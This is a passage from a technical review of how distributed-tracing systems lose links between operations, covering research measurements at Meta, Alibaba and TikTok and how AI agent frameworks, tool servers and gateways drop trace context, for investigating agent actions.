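| Tail sampling in which programs wait while sending spans | 47 of about 60 per second, at 6,000 requests per second | 42% | 72.2 MB/s |
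| Hindsight | 99–100% at every load | Under 3.5% | 2.6 MB/s |

At full load, tail sampling captured fewer complete problem traces than head sampling, because 98.8% of the traces it captured had lost spans. These losses happened because queues filled up, not because the sampling rules called for them, so a system set to record everything can still lose part of nearly every trace when it is busy.

Hindsight also has to drop data if triggers fire too often. In a second test, one faulty trigger fired on half of all requests. The system still captured about 100% of the traces for two rarer triggers, and about 2,000 complete traces per second overall. Every machine ranks traces by the same hash of the trace identifier, so overloaded machines all discard the same traces. Without that rule, each machine might discard a piece of a different trace, leaving many traces incomplete.

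A trigger can also collect traces other than the one that showed the symptom, which is useful when one agent's actions disrupt another's. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a distributed file system by sending ten resource-intensive requests that briefly backed up a queue. The trigger fired on a small request delayed behind them and also collected the traces of the ten requests that had most recently left the queue, which included those that caused the delay. For agents, an equivalent trigger might fire on a damaged database record and collect the traces of the last ten agents to touch the same table. Ordinary tail sampling can't easily do this because it divides traces among collectors by identifier, so related traces may go to different collectors.

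The trigger has to fire before the data is overwritten. With only 10 MB of memory per machine, a delay of half a second cut the share of complete traces from nearly 100% to 58%. With 100 MB, the share stayed above 90% for delays of up to three seconds but fell below 20% by 6.4 seconds. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the default of 1 GB allows about a minute, but a trace is complete only if the trigger fires before any of its machines overwrites its data. In the clean-up, a trigger on "more than 1,000 rows deleted" would have fired over four minutes after the main agent made its plan. With a one-minute limit, the records of the plan and subagent C's query would already have been overwritten.

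That minute is for a busy web service, though, and agents probably write spans much more slowly. A machine whose agents write 100 kB per second would take nearly three hours to overwrite 1 GB. That is long enough for the clean-up, but not for a mistake that someone discovers three days later. Retroactive sampling is also no longer confined to research. VictoriaMetrics (2026), a company that sells monitoring software, presented a version for OpenTelemetry at the KubeCon Europe conference and reports that it needs much less network traffic, processing and memory than tail sampling.

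I would trust Hindsight's capture rate less for agents for a different reason.

The tests supplied the symptom, either by marking requests or by injecting errors and delays, so a rate of 99–100% measures how reliably Hindsight fetches a trace once something has flagged it, not how often anything would flag a harmful action by an agent. Web requests also recur, so engineers can learn which symptoms need a trigger, but an agent's run may last hours and never recur.

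### Keeping part of every trace

Head, tail and retroactive sampling all keep or discard whole traces. In *Trace Sampling 2.0*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) object that engineers can't predict which traces they will need, and cite research in which up to 27.17% of searches for a trace failed. Their system, Autoscope, keeps a few spans from every trace. Astraea, an earlier system by Toslali and colleagues, also selects individual spans, based on how much their durations vary. Autoscope also uses the program's source code.

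Autoscope first analyses the code to find calls that always occur together. For example, if every path through a booking program that checks a seat also looks up its price, and vice versa, then a span for either call implies the other. It keeps at least one span from each such group, preferring spans with unusual durations, and discards most of the rest. Software can later rebuild the missing spans from the code and estimate their durations from historical averages.

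Wu and colleagues tested Autoscope on two open-source applications, a train-ticket shop and a social network, after injecting faults such as overloaded processors, network delays and errors in the code. Autoscope kept about 15% of the spans in one application and 25% in the other, including an average of 98.1% of the faulty spans. Random selection at the same rates captured 20% of the faulty spans, and the best method that kept whole traces captured 92.3%. With Autoscope's code analysis, four automatic fault-finding programs ranked the true cause first in 61% of cases on average, compared with 27% without it, apparently because unusual spans are of little use without the structure around them.

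Rebuilt spans can mislead an investigator. A rebuilt entry for the deletion might give a duration of forty milliseconds because deletions usually take that long, and it would not list the customers. The entry might appear even if the program had crashed just before deleting anything, because the code normally goes on to the deletion. Such a log would need to mark which entries a program recorded and which software inferred afterwards.

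This method can also infer less from an agent's code, which may contain little more than a loop that calls whichever tool the model chooses during the run. In that case, one tool call doesn't imply another. Autoscope could still drop some of the routine steps inside each tool, but it would have to keep every tool call.

### What the recorder loses

Even with sampling off, spans can disappear before they leave the program that recorded them. OpenTelemetry's usual exporter queues finished spans in the program's memory and sends them in batches. The *Environment Variable Specification* sets the default queue size at 2,048 spans and the largest batch at 512. The exporter waits five seconds between exports and allows 30 seconds for each one.

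When the queue is full, the C++ library drops spans, according to OpenTelemetry's *Struct BatchSpanProcessorOptions*. The Go library has the same defaults and also drops spans, though OpenTelemetry's *batch_span_processor.go* lets developers make the program wait instead. If the collector stops responding while the queue is empty, the arithmetic is roughly as follows:

| Spans written per second | Time until the queue is full | Spans lost in a one-minute stall |
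|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 minutes 25 seconds | None |
| 100 | 20 seconds | 3,952 of 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 seconds | 57,952 of 60,000 |

A single agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model may never reach ten spans per second. A hundred subagents in one process would fill the queue in 20 seconds if each wrote one span per second. The exporter drops new spans and keeps those already queued, so the log would cover the start of the stall and omit the rest.

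If the operating system kills the process, every span in the queue is lost. In normal operation that is about five seconds of work, or 100 spans for a program that writes 20 per second. During a stall, it can be a full queue of 2,048 spans. The process also loses the span of any operation still under way, because OpenTelemetry's libraries pass a span to the exporter only when it ends. This hardly matters for a web request that takes 50 milliseconds. But if a subagent's process dies three hours into a run, the log will contain the tool calls it completed earlier but not the span for the run itself. Those tool calls become orphan spans, because the missing span is the parent that linked them.

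Hindsight avoids some of this loss by keeping its spans in memory that outlives the application, so a separate program can still read them after a crash, though not after the whole machine fails. Another option is to make the program wait while it sends its spans, which reduced peak throughput by 42% in the 93-service test. This would probably be less of a problem for agents than for web services, because a model call often takes seconds and a log entry would add only a few milliseconds. However, a collector that stopped responding could then hold up the agent as well.

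### Recording from the operating system

A recorder can also run in the operating system, where it can observe network messages even if a program's developers added no tracing. This makes it a useful source for a second record. In *ChainScope*, Hong, Castellano and colleagues (2026) compared their own recorder of this kind, also called ChainScope, with two existing ones, DeepFlow and Beyla. All three use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

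The first test sent 100,000 requests through a web server and a proxy. ChainScope reconstructed every trace completely, Beyla 90% of them and DeepFlow 21%. The two older tools did much better with 1,000 to 10,000 requests. Hong and colleagues suspect that these tools either misinterpreted asynchronous work or missed spans because of their own processing load.

The second test used a hotel-booking application and varied the number of simultaneous requests. With one request at a time, none of the tools lost any traces. With 5,000 at once, Beyla reconstructed almost none of the traces. ChainScope, when set to record everything, lost 19.4% of the traces that crossed between machines and almost none of the traces that stayed on one machine.

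Beyla, DeepFlow and ChainScope lost links for different technical reasons. The application used gRPC, a protocol that can carry many requests over one connection. Beyla writes the context into each request's header, but fails to do so if the memory buffer is full. DeepFlow matches the two ends of a connection by the sequence numbers of the packets, but Linux merges neighbouring packets under load, so the numbers no longer agree. ChainScope puts its identifiers in a part of the packet header that may be too small for several requests at once. In all three cases, links were lost because requests arrived together, so every tool would get a perfect score in a test that sends one request at a time.

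Sampling reduced ChainScope's losses between machines to 0.3%, but that figure covers only the 1% of traces it selected. Any given request therefore had just under a 1% chance of leaving a usable trace, compared with about 80% when ChainScope recorded everything. Recording everything is much better for investigating a single incident, despite the higher loss rate.

### Guessing links from timing

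If a log contains operations but not the links between them, timing can help to restore the links. *TraceWeaver* (Ashok, Harsh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for doing this when services don't pass on any context. The method also requires information about which services each service calls and in what order, obtained by replaying requests one at a time in a test environment.

Suppose requests P and Q reach a service at 0 and 4 milliseconds, and the service calls a database at 6 and 9 milliseconds. TraceWeaver first rules out impossible matches, such as a call that began before the request arrived or ended after the service had replied. Both pairings are possible here, so it needs an estimate of how long the service usually takes before calling the database. The average delay is the same for either pairing, because it equals the calls' average start time minus the requests' average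 arrival time, or 7.5 − 2 = 5.5 milliseconds. Matching P with the first call and Q with the second is more plausible, because it gives delays of 6 and 5 milliseconds, which are closer to this average than the 9 and 2 milliseconds given by the opposite match.

TraceWeaver does this for many requests together, so that no call gets two parents. It then uses the matches to improve its estimate of the delays, and repeats the process. Concurrency makes matching harder. If Q had arrived half a millisecond after P, the two pairings would differ so little that ordinary variation in the delays could hide which one was right.

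On a set of test applications, TraceWeaver reconstructed traces with 93% accuracy, compared with 70% for the best alternative. One alternative assumed that each thread handles one request from start to finish. Its accuracy was 80% at low load but fell quickly as the load rose, because the applications passed requests between threads.

Ashok and colleagues also used Alibaba's published traces, which contain only 0.5% of the original requests. These requests are so far apart in time that matching them is very easy, so the researchers shortened the gaps between them by factors of up to 15,000 while leaving each service's own delays unchanged. Every method became less accurate as the factor rose, but TraceWeaver was still 80–99% accurate under a range of high loads.

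This accuracy is good enough for questions about many requests at once. In one test, TraceWeaver correctly identified the two services that were slowing down the slowest 2% of requests, since a few wrong traces barely affected the result. Investigating a single incident leaves less room for error. If the incident spans five traces and each independently has a 93% chance of being right, all five are right about 70% of the time. TraceWeaver also gives each service a confidence score, which correlated strongly with actual accuracy (0.89), so an investigator could see which services' links are less reliable.

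Agents' calls would be much harder to link, because TraceWeaver can't handle requests whose later calls are highly unpredictable, and an agent chooses its next call as it goes. The method also estimates typical delays from many similar requests, whereas an agent may perform a task only once, with model calls that take anything from a second to several minutes. In the clean-up, the deletion job waited in its queue for four minutes, so timing alone couldn't distinguish it from any other job waiting there. Ashok and colleagues suggest that comparing the contents of requests could improve accuracy. Here, that would probably link the deletion to subagent C, because the same 12,000 customer numbers appear in the subagent's query result and in the deletion.

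## Measurements of missing links in large production systems

Researchers have looked for missing links in traces from Meta, Alibaba and TikTok. The systems ran web services, not AI agents, but the results are the best base rates available. Nobody has a complete log of a production system to compare a trace with, so each study counts signs that something is missing, and its figures exclude any loss that leaves no sign. At Meta, the sign is a call that the caller recorded and the receiver did not. At Alibaba, it is a gap or conflict in the numbering of calls, and at TikTok, it is a call that seems to have no cause.

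### Call paths that end early at Meta

Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan (2023), in *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture*, analysed 6.5 million traces that Meta's tracing system, Canopy, collected in one day. Canopy notes each message in the sender's record. If the receiver's record is missing, Canopy puts a placeholder in the trace, and the path ends there because the receiver's later actions are missing too. Huye and colleagues give three causes: the receiver had reached a limit on how much trace data it could record, its records were lost, or it had no tracing code. They don't report how common each cause was.

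A placeholder that stands for a database does little harm, since a database is usually the last step. But most placeholders stood for services that Huye and colleagues couldn't identify, and the trace didn't show what happened after that point.

The traces cover three types of request. Depth is the number of services on a trace's longest path:

| Request type | Traces in one day | Average depth | Where paths ended early |
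|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers managing their campaigns | 3.2 million | 2.6 | Mainly beyond the average depth |
| Updates after a user opens the notifications tab | 87,000 | 3.8 | Mainly beyond the average depth |
| Ranking of posts and other items | 3.3 million | 2.3 | 80% of the paths that reached depth 3 |

None of the placeholders at depth 3 in the ranking traces stood for a known database. Ranking traces seldom went that deep, so most were still intact, and a team that judged its tracing by a typical trace would see nothing wrong. In the clean-up example, the deletion is at depth 5, after the request, the subagent's run, the queueing of the job and the job's run.

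Meta's losses came partly from longer chains having more chances to break, as the *q*^*d* formula describes, and partly from deeper calls being less reliable individually. Huye and colleagues measured the share of calls at each depth that ended in a placeholder. A call is counted only if its caller's record survived, so the share would be the same at every depth if all calls were equally reliable. It was higher for deeper calls. Load is a likely reason. The notification traces had a median depth of only 4 but a median of 472 calls at their widest level. Services deep inside the system therefore handle many calls for each user request, and they probably reach their recording limits sooner.

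Traces at Meta can also miss the start of a request. Engineers can attach a recording rule to any service, and the ranking traces start at the ranking service rather than at the user's request. Notification requests also call the ranking service, but the notification and ranking rules sample independently, so they rarely capture the same request.

Long pauses can also keep records out of automatic analysis. Canopy treats a trace as finished when no new records have arrived for a fixed time. Later records go into a separate batch, and Meta's automatic analyses run only on the first batch. If that fixed time were shorter than the deletion job's four-minute wait in the queue, the analyses would miss the deletion even though every record had arrived.

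### Rebuilding Alibaba's traces

Alibaba has published traces from 2021 and 2022, so outsiders can check them. *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba's Microservice Call-graph Datasets* (Huye, Liu and Sambasivan, 2024) examines all 20 million traces in the 2021 release, which were collected over 12 hours, and 12 hours of the much larger 2022 release.

Each row in the data names the caller and the receiver and gives the call a dotted number that encodes its ancestry. If call 0.2 reaches service B, then B's first call is 0.2.1, and the first call that follows from that one is 0.2.1.1. A call that expects a reply should have two rows, one from each side. Almost every trace broke these rules somewhere:

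| Problem | Traces affected, 2021 | Traces affected, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| One of a call's two rows is missing | 99.48% | 85.77% |
| The name of a service is missing | 94.2% | 67.05% |
| All rows for a call are missing | 35.23% | 11.42% |
| The caller is not the service that the previous call reached | 33% | 7.94% |
| A call number has too many rows | 30.16% | 6.86% |
| One call number leads to several receivers | 26.84% | 2.56% |

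The two most common problems are mild, because the surviving row or a neighbouring call usually supplies the missing information. The other four can distort the shape of the trace. Huye and colleagues attribute the problems to lost data and to services that give several outgoing calls the same number.

Their program, Casper, uses the overlap between the numbers and the names to restore missing calls. Suppose a trace has call 0.2 from A to B and call 0.2.1.1 from C to D, but no row for 0.2.1. The numbering shows that exactly one call is missing between them, and the names show that it went from B to C.

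Calls that share a number are harder to reconstruct. In another of the paper's examples, service B labels all its calls 0.3.1. Four rows lead to C and one leads to D. Calls to C require a reply and have two rows each, while the call to D goes through a message queue and has one. Casper infers that B called C at least twice and D once, and gives each call its own number. It can then attach a later call made by D, because B called D only once. A later call made by C could belong to either of two calls, so Casper removes it and everything below it. An agent log would have the same ambiguity if an agent started two subagents under the same name and number.

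TraceWeaver, the timing-based method, would pick the more probable parent in such a case. Casper keeps only the links that the data clearly determine, so it loses some traces, but the remaining links are more useful as evidence about a single incident. Casper raised the share of correctly rebuilt traces from 58.32% to 83.82% among 2.2 million sampled traces from 2021, and from 86.42% to 98.6% among 5.1 million from 2022. The two releases may cover different applications, so the higher starting share in 2022 isn't necessarily an improvement.

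"Correctly rebuilt" means Casper could place every call it had evidence of. If the last call on a path is missing, there is no later number to reveal the gap, just as a hash chain doesn't reveal that someone has cut off its end. The deletion in the clean-up is the last call on its path, so if its own rows were missing, Casper would report a complete trace, although it could restore a lost step between the request and the deletion.

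Researchers who discard damaged traces and study the rest get a distorted sample, made up mostly of simple requests. In the 2021 sample, traces that needed no repair averaged 12 calls, while all traces averaged 33 after Casper's repairs. These figures imply that the damaged traces averaged about 62 calls, roughly five times as many as the undamaged ones.

Casper depends on redundant information that most logs don't have. In OpenTelemetry's format, a span carries its parent's identifier but not its grandparent's. If the parent's span is missing, the child still has its identifier, so a reader can see that a span is missing but can't follow the chain any further up. Alibaba's numbers avoid this problem but make messages larger, since each number grows with the depth of the call.

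### Which records go missing

Huye's doctoral dissertation, *Characterizing Microservices and Accommodating Tracing Observability Loss* (2026), counts holes, meaning runs of one or more missing records along a path. In one hour of Alibaba's 2021 data, 41.21% of traces had at least one hole, compared with 9.72% in an hour of the 2022 data and 5.72% of Uber's traces.

Most holes consisted of a single missing call (58.28% in the 2021 data and 70.58% in the 2022 data). But traces with holes often had many. The worst 1% of them had at least 84 holes in the 2021 data, 17 in the 2022 data and 193 at Uber. Larger traces have more room for holes, but the numbers are also consistent with losses coming in bursts when something fails or overloads.

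Researchers don't know why records go missing at Uber, and those who asked Alibaba have had no definitive answer. Huye suspects overloaded tracing software, and expects services at the ends of paths, such as databases and caches, to lose the most records because they often carry the highest load. If this is right, records are most likely to go missing when a service behaves unusually, which is also when an investigator is most likely to want them.

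It would also be risky to fill gaps in a trace by assuming that callers made their usual calls. Huye found that 40.49% of callers in the 2021 data varied the set of services they called in ways that the trace couldn't explain, and these callers made 59.73% of all calls. In the 2022 data, only 3.92% of callers did this, but they made 39.31% of the calls.

Huye's proposed remedy, called a bridge, stores a trace's structure in more than one place. Each service adds its span's identifier to a list that travels with the request, and later records include the list. If the records of B and C are missing, D's record still lists A, B, C and D in order. The most detailed version also numbers the start and end of each call a service makes, so a reader can tell which calls overlapped. In the clean-up, this would show that subagents B and C ran at the same time, but not which reached the database first.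 A lighter version replaces the list with a compact filter that can test whether a known span is an ancestor but can't identify missing spans.

Huye has built a prototype on OpenTelemetry and measured its overhead, but has not yet measured how accurately it rebuilds traces. A bridge can repair the loss of a record only if the last record on the path survives and every service passes the context on. If a queue drops the context, the list is lost with it.

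### Telling breaks from legitimate calls at TikTok

In the TikTok study, Dang and colleagues looked for broken handoffs, meaning calls whose metrics didn't name the upstream method that had led to them. On July 28, 2025, they classified 673 of 1,133 services (59.4%) as having at least one break.

Such a call can also be perfectly legitimate, because a timer or a maintenance task has no request behind it. To find out how often this was so, Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 suspicious calls from 73 services:

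| What they found | Share of suspicious calls |
|---|---|
| No user request caused the call, or developers had detached it on purpose | 53.3% |
| The call's lifetime or configuration didn't match the available context | 20.2% |
| The call continued a request but had lost its context | 15.6% |
| The call came from a helper process with no identity of its own | 10.8% |

If the deletion in the clean-up had lost its context, it could have looked like scheduled maintenance. At TikTok's rates, an investigator who knew only that the call had no parent would judge it more than three times as likely to be legitimate as to have lost its context. A missing parent is therefore weak evidence of a fault, and investigators will often naturally choose the reassuring explanation. The mix of causes also suggests that the 59.4% figure may be too high, since Dang and colleagues drew their candidates from the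 same metrics.

Symptoms usually appeared far from the start of the request. Of 123 broken calls, 91.1% were at least five services deep and 80.5% at least eight, so an engineer may have to search a lot of code to find a break. These figures don't establish whether deeper calls break more often at TikTok, as they do in Meta's data, because there is no matching figure for TikTok's intact calls. In 20 cases, repairing a break by hand took a median of 90 minutes, not counting review and release. At that pace, repairing one break in each of the 673 services would take about 1,000 hours.

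### Replaying the work to find the break

The authors' system, Backstitch, automates much of the search. It gives a coding agent tools to replay traffic, read source code across many repositories and deploy test versions. A broken link damages the record of the work but not the work itself, so Backstitch can run the same work again and watch what happens:

1. It deploys the unchanged service in a test environment and notes which suspicious calls occur while the service is idle.
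2. It replays the relevant requests. A suspicious call that appears only now depends on those requests, while one that also appeared in the idle service comes from a timer, a start-up task or similar activity.
3. It searches the source code backwards from the call for the last point at which the work still had its context.
4. It changes the code there and replays the same requests. The repair passes if the work still runs, the ordinary tests succeed, the call no longer looks like the start of something new, and no unrelated work has joined the request.

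Ordinary tests can't detect lost context on their own, because the request succeeds with or without it. The replay shows that a call depends on a request, but only the source code can reveal whether an engineer detached the call deliberately.

Before changing anything, Backstitch has to determine three things about each handoff: whether the later work belongs to the request (causality), whether it may outlive the request (lifetime), and whether it belongs to one request, several or none (attribution).

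Offline methods such as Casper can restore missing causal links in a log, which may be enough for an investigator, but they can't help systems that need the context while the work runs. For example, if a deletion job doesn't carry a user's identity, a system that checks permissions by user can't apply the right rule when the job runs.

In a test on 78 past breaks, Backstitch with the model GPT-5.4 always edited the code at a location that human engineers had also repaired. Without its written guidance on how to repair each kind of handoff, it still found all 78 locations, but at least 39 of its repairs were clearly wrong. Ten of those used the wrong method for a task that repeats on a timer.

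### What 112 days of repairs achieved

For their main results, Dang and colleagues counted each combination of calling service, receiving service and method (here, a "call type") once, however often the call ran. Between April 28 and August 18, 2026, the share of broken call types fell from 20.12% (4,947 of 24,590) to 8.55% (2,235 of 26,136), excluding known exceptions such as periodic calls. With the exceptions included, the share fell from 32.52% to 19.82%.

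The decline can't be attributed to Backstitch alone, because engineers also made repairs by hand during those 112 days, and the traffic and the software changed. Dang and colleagues therefore present it as context and not as a measure of the system's effect. The rate fell from 13.59% to 5.93% for calls in the programming language Go, but only from 63.48% to 58.33% for those in Java. Links could therefore be much more likely to be missing for an agent whose tools run on an old Java service than the company-wide rate implies.

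The evidence is stronger for 240 call types in 16 services, for which Dang and colleagues could date the first release after the repair. The break rate was 90.46% over the two weeks before that release, 8.70% in the first week after it, and 4.69% over the rest of the month. It fell from 79.92% on the day before the release to 16.46% on the day of the release. The calls hadn't stopped, because they kept appearing in the metrics. Such a sudden drop is hard to explain without the repairs.

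The 4.69% is a poor guide to how often repairs work, because the 240 came from repairs that production data had already confirmed. When Backstitch ran without an engineer's supervision, it repaired 192 of the 280 deployed cases with a recorded outcome (68.6%). Confirmed repairs seem to last, since no break returned among the 82 repaired calls that continued a request and remained observable for 30 days.

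Repairs can also reveal hidden breaks. In the part of the system that serves TikTok's main video feed, the first search found 586 services with a suspected break, and the second found 637 more. The next four found 414, 157, 51 and 37. Some of the later finds came from changes to the software, but others were visible only because engineers had repaired a link further up. A company that measures its broken links only once, before repairing any, will probably miss some.

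Changing the tracing code can itself distort measurements. On June 11, 2026, a service owner rolled back a release after the reported response time rose by about 300%, although the service had not slowed down. The release had also upgraded a tracing library, which recorded its own periodic calls as incoming requests, so the response-time figures included the durations of those calls.

### Percentages of different things

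The published rates range from under 2% to 80%, largely because the studies count different things. The table also includes the failed trace searches mentioned earlier, which *Mint* (2024), a paper on reducing tracing overhead, measured at Alibaba over 30 days.

| Company and data | What the study counted | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, published in 2023 | Paths in ranking traces that reached depth 3 | 80% |
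| Alibaba, 2021 | Traces whose shape needed repair | 41.68% |
| Alibaba, 2022 | Traces whose shape needed repair | 13.58% |
| Uber | Traces with at least one hole | 5.72% |
| Alibaba, published in 2024 | Searches for a trace | 27.17% |
| TikTok, July 2025 | Services | 59.4% |
| TikTok, August 2026 | Call types | 8.55% |
| TikTok, August 2026 | Calls, weighted by traffic | 1.87% |

Averaging these numbers would be meaningless, because the rate for a single system can vary widely depending on whether it counts services, call types, calls or requests. If a system has 1,000 services that each make ten types of call, and 600 of the services have one type that loses its trace context, then 60% of services have a break but only 6% of call types do. If each broken type carries a tenth of the average traffic per type, 0.6% of calls lose their context. A request that makes 30 calls then has about a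 17% chance of at least one break, assuming that breaks are independent.

On a typical day before the repairs, 90.46% of the 240 call types that TikTok repaired were broken, but the broken ones carried only 18.13% of the group's traffic. Most of the breaks were therefore in rarely used calls, which can still have serious effects, such as deleting 12,000 customers.

Companies define "service" differently. *Complexity at Scale* (Winchester, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 64,800 services in Alibaba's 2022 data, compared with 18,500 at Meta, although Meta ran over six times as many copies of its services. One possible reason is that Alibaba divides its software into smaller pieces. Within Alibaba, 1% of services received 87% of all calls, while 21% received fewer than ten calls in two weeks. A rate per service gives a rarely called service the same weight as one that handles billions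 of calls.

None of these studies measured the share of chains that are unbroken from a request to its final action, which would be the most useful number for a single incident. Alibaba's rate per trace comes closest, but it doesn't count missing final actions. TikTok's rate per call type is more useful to someone who already knows which calls the agent made and can look up whether each tends to break.

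### From web services to agents

The ways links break should carry over to agents better than the rates at which they break. Agents also rely on queues, callbacks and batches, and their work continues when the context is lost, without alerting anyone to the break. The tools that agents call can also be uninstrumented, like some of Meta's services. *ExecWeave* (2026), a paper on recording what agent software does, points out that application spans can't independently confirm an effect if a tool has no tracing code, or if the span only records what the tool was supposed to do. A recorder in the operating system can observe the effect but may not be able to match it to a request, so the paper treats the two as complements.

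Losses from overload probably matter less for agents, which write few spans, but a broken handoff in the code would affect an agent however few calls it makes. TikTok had shared libraries that passed context along automatically, and its breaks occurred on the paths that those libraries didn't cover. A small company could do better or worse, because it may have no such libraries but also has far fewer handoffs to get right.

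A bigger difference is that TikTok's systems ran the same calls day after day, so its engineers could find a broken call type and confirm a repair by watching the call run again. If an agent takes a path only once, engineers can do neither, and they might not discover a break in it until an investigation.

Replay also needs changes. If Backstitch's test sent the employee's clean-up request to the agent again, the model might start different subagents or choose different tools, and a difference between the two runs would no longer show which calls the request had caused. Engineers could instead feed the model's recorded replies to the harness in a test environment with a copy of the database. The same tool calls would then occur, and the harness, queue or worker would probably drop the same links as before, this time where engineers could observe it.

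## How agent software loses context: documentation, defect reports and literature reviews

Nobody appears to have counted broken links in agent software the way Dang and colleagues counted them at TikTok. The available evidence consists of official documentation, records of changes to tracing code, users' complaints, two surveys of the research and one developer's audit of a private system. These sources provide more information about how links break than about how frequently they break, because documentation often specifies exactly which handoffs carry the context.

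### Async tasks and thread pools

Many agent frameworks are written in Python, where OpenTelemetry keeps the current span in a context variable. The variable's value depends on which thread or asynchronous task reads it. The *contextvars* page in Python's documentation describes the module that manages these variables.

Parent links usually survive when an agent runs its tool calls as asyncio tasks, which take turns on one thread. *Threads and asyncio*, part of the documentation for nodrill, a Python library built on context variables, explains that creating a task copies the current context and that anything the task sets afterwards stays inside it. If the main agent starts three subagents as tasks, each gets the right parent and none can overwrite another's.

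Because the context is copied only once, the log can contain a wrong link instead of a missing one. If a request starts a long-running task that takes tool calls from a shared list, the task keeps that request's context, so the log may attribute every call to that request, including calls made for other requests. Attaching the context to each item on the list avoids this. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*, part of an agent framework's documentation, describes a wrapper that attaches context to each message in a session with a tool server.

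Thread pools, which are sets of threads waiting for work, are less forgiving. In standard builds of Python, a pool does not copy the context of the code that submits a job. Here, subagent C hands its database query to a pool:

```python
from concurrent.futures import ThreadPoolExecutor
from opentelemetry import trace

tracer = trace.get_tracer("cleanup")
pool = ThreadPoolExecutor()

def find_inactive():
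    with tracer.start_as_current_span("database query"):
        ...  # ask the database for customers with a blank date

with tracer.start_as_current_span("subagent C"):
    pool.submit(find_inactive)
```

The query works, but the pool's thread starts with an empty context. The tracing code finds no current span there and makes "database query" the root of a new trace. To correct this, the developer copies the context and runs the function inside the copy:

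```python
from contextvars import copy_context

with tracer.start_as_current_span("subagent C"):
    pool.submit(copy_context().run, find_inactive)
```

Parallel tool calls each need their own copy, because Python raises an error if two threads enter the same context object at once.

Programmers can easily lose context without noticing when they move work from an async task to a thread. Python has two common functions for moving the work. The newer one, `asyncio.to_thread`, copies the context, but the older one, `run_in_executor`, does not, and Python's developers declined in 2018 to change it. Both return the same result to the caller, so a test of the tool's output passes even when the context is lost.

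### Subagents and queued jobs

When a subagent runs on another machine, the framework has to send the context with it. AWS's *AGENTSEC05-BP02 Implement distributed tracing for agent interactions*, security guidance from Amazon's cloud business, lists three common mistakes: giving each agent a new trace identifier instead of passing on the original, tracing direct calls but not queues, and leaving tool calls out of the trace. It adds that programs reading from a queue frequently start a new trace. The guidance doesn't quantify "common" or "frequently", though AWS presumably sees many customers' systems.

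AWS recommends a second identifier, the correlation ID, which the application creates and copies into every message. If the worker in the clean-up started a new trace, the correlation ID would still connect the deletion to the employee's request. But it would not show which subagent queued the job, because A, B and C all carry the same ID. AWS also advises putting the current trace identifier in each message, but the three subagents share that too. To identify the subagent, an investigator would need the identifier of the span that queued the job.

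The agent's label can also be missing. OpenTelemetry's conventions require a span for running an agent to include the agent's name and identifier only if the application has them. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for agents on the Kubernetes platform, would send a user identifier and an agent identifier with every request as "baggage", labels that travel alongside the trace context. This would help distinguish agents that share an account, but each program would still have to copy the labels into its spans because baggage isn't logged automatically.

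### Tool servers

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for messages between an agent's software and the servers that offer tools. MCP messages have a field called `_meta` for context because an HTTP header is not enough to carry it. A tool server on the same computer may receive its messages through a plain text stream with no headers, and several tool calls can share one connection.

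The version dated July 28, 2026 reserves three names in that field for trace context, including traceparent. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires the values to follow the W3C format when they are present, but does not require clients to send them. By contrast, a server must reject any request that lacks the protocol's version number. A tool call without trace context is valid, so the tool runs and no error appears. *Tracing the Agentic Loop* (Oh, 2026) told developers that the new version mandates W3C tracing, which could lead them to assume that their tools already have it.

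Standardizing the names was still worthwhile. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal that did so, if one program wrote "traceparent" and another looked for "io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent", the trace would break even though both were built to pass it on.

What happens in practice depends on the library at each end:

- In the Python library, a change that Kludex (2026) proposed on March 31 adds spans for the client and the server and passes the context between them. The library records those spans only if the user has configured tracing.
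- The Ruby library delivers the trace fields to the tool untouched. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the developer has to connect them to a tracing system.
- Strands Agents adds the context to outgoing calls. On the receiving side, it covers only servers in the same process, and does so by altering private parts of version 1 of the Python library. Version 2 passes the context on natively.

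An upgrade at one end can therefore repair a link or break it, with no change to the agent.

The July version also removed the session identifier, a possible substitute for trace context. Previously, a server that used sessions gave the client this identifier, and the client attached it to every later request. An investigator with no trace could have used it to group calls by session. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that any copy of a server can now handle any request, which simplifies large deployments. A server that needs to keep state between calls returns a handle, such as a shopping basket number, and the model passes it back as an argument in later calls.

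With such handles, the model itself has to link one call to the next, which is fragile in long runs. Ding and colleagues warn that when an agent condenses its memory, the summary can lose the exact identifier or handle that a later action needs. Even if the model keeps the handle, the log may omit it, because OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out tool arguments by default.

MCP's own request numbers are a poor replacement. They must be unique only among one sender's unanswered requests, so the same number can recur later or come from another client. According to the changelog of Model Context Protocol (2026), a client also can no longer resume a broken response stream and must resend the request under a new number. If the tool had already acted when the connection failed, the log may show two apparently separate calls for one intended action, and the action may have happened twice. An idempotency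 key in the arguments would connect the two calls and could prevent the second action.

### Gateways that drop headers

Companies often place a gateway between their agents and outside services to control access and costs. The gateway receives each request and sends a new one to the service, so the trace continues only if the gateway copies the context into the new request.

tianpan.co's *The traceparent header your gateway dropped between LLM call and tool execution* describes three products that may not do this. Bifrost links its own spans to the incoming trace but leaves the context out of its requests to model providers. LiteLLM forwards only approved headers, and traceparent is not among them by default. Portkey forwards the header if someone configures it to. This is a personal blog's account of other companies' software, and defaults change. The post also calls OpenTelemetry's agent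 conventions finalized, which they are not, so the current documentation of each gateway is a safer guide.

Losing the header on the way to a model provider does little harm. According to the post, Anthropic and OpenAI don't take part in their customers' traces, so their side of the call would be missing anyway. Losing it on the way to a tool server is serious, because the missing half of the trace contains the action.

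MCP's `_meta` field is in the message body, so a filter on headers does not affect it. But the example requests in the Kube Agentic Networking proposal carry traceparent in an HTTP header and have no `_meta` field. If a client followed that example and a server read only `_meta`, the trace would break between them even though each followed a documented practice.

In one of those examples, an agent tries to delete a customer's data, and the gateway refuses because the user lacks permission. The agent's span for the tool call still has the status "OK". Only the gateway's spans show the refusal, so someone who read only the agent's spans could conclude that the data had been deleted.

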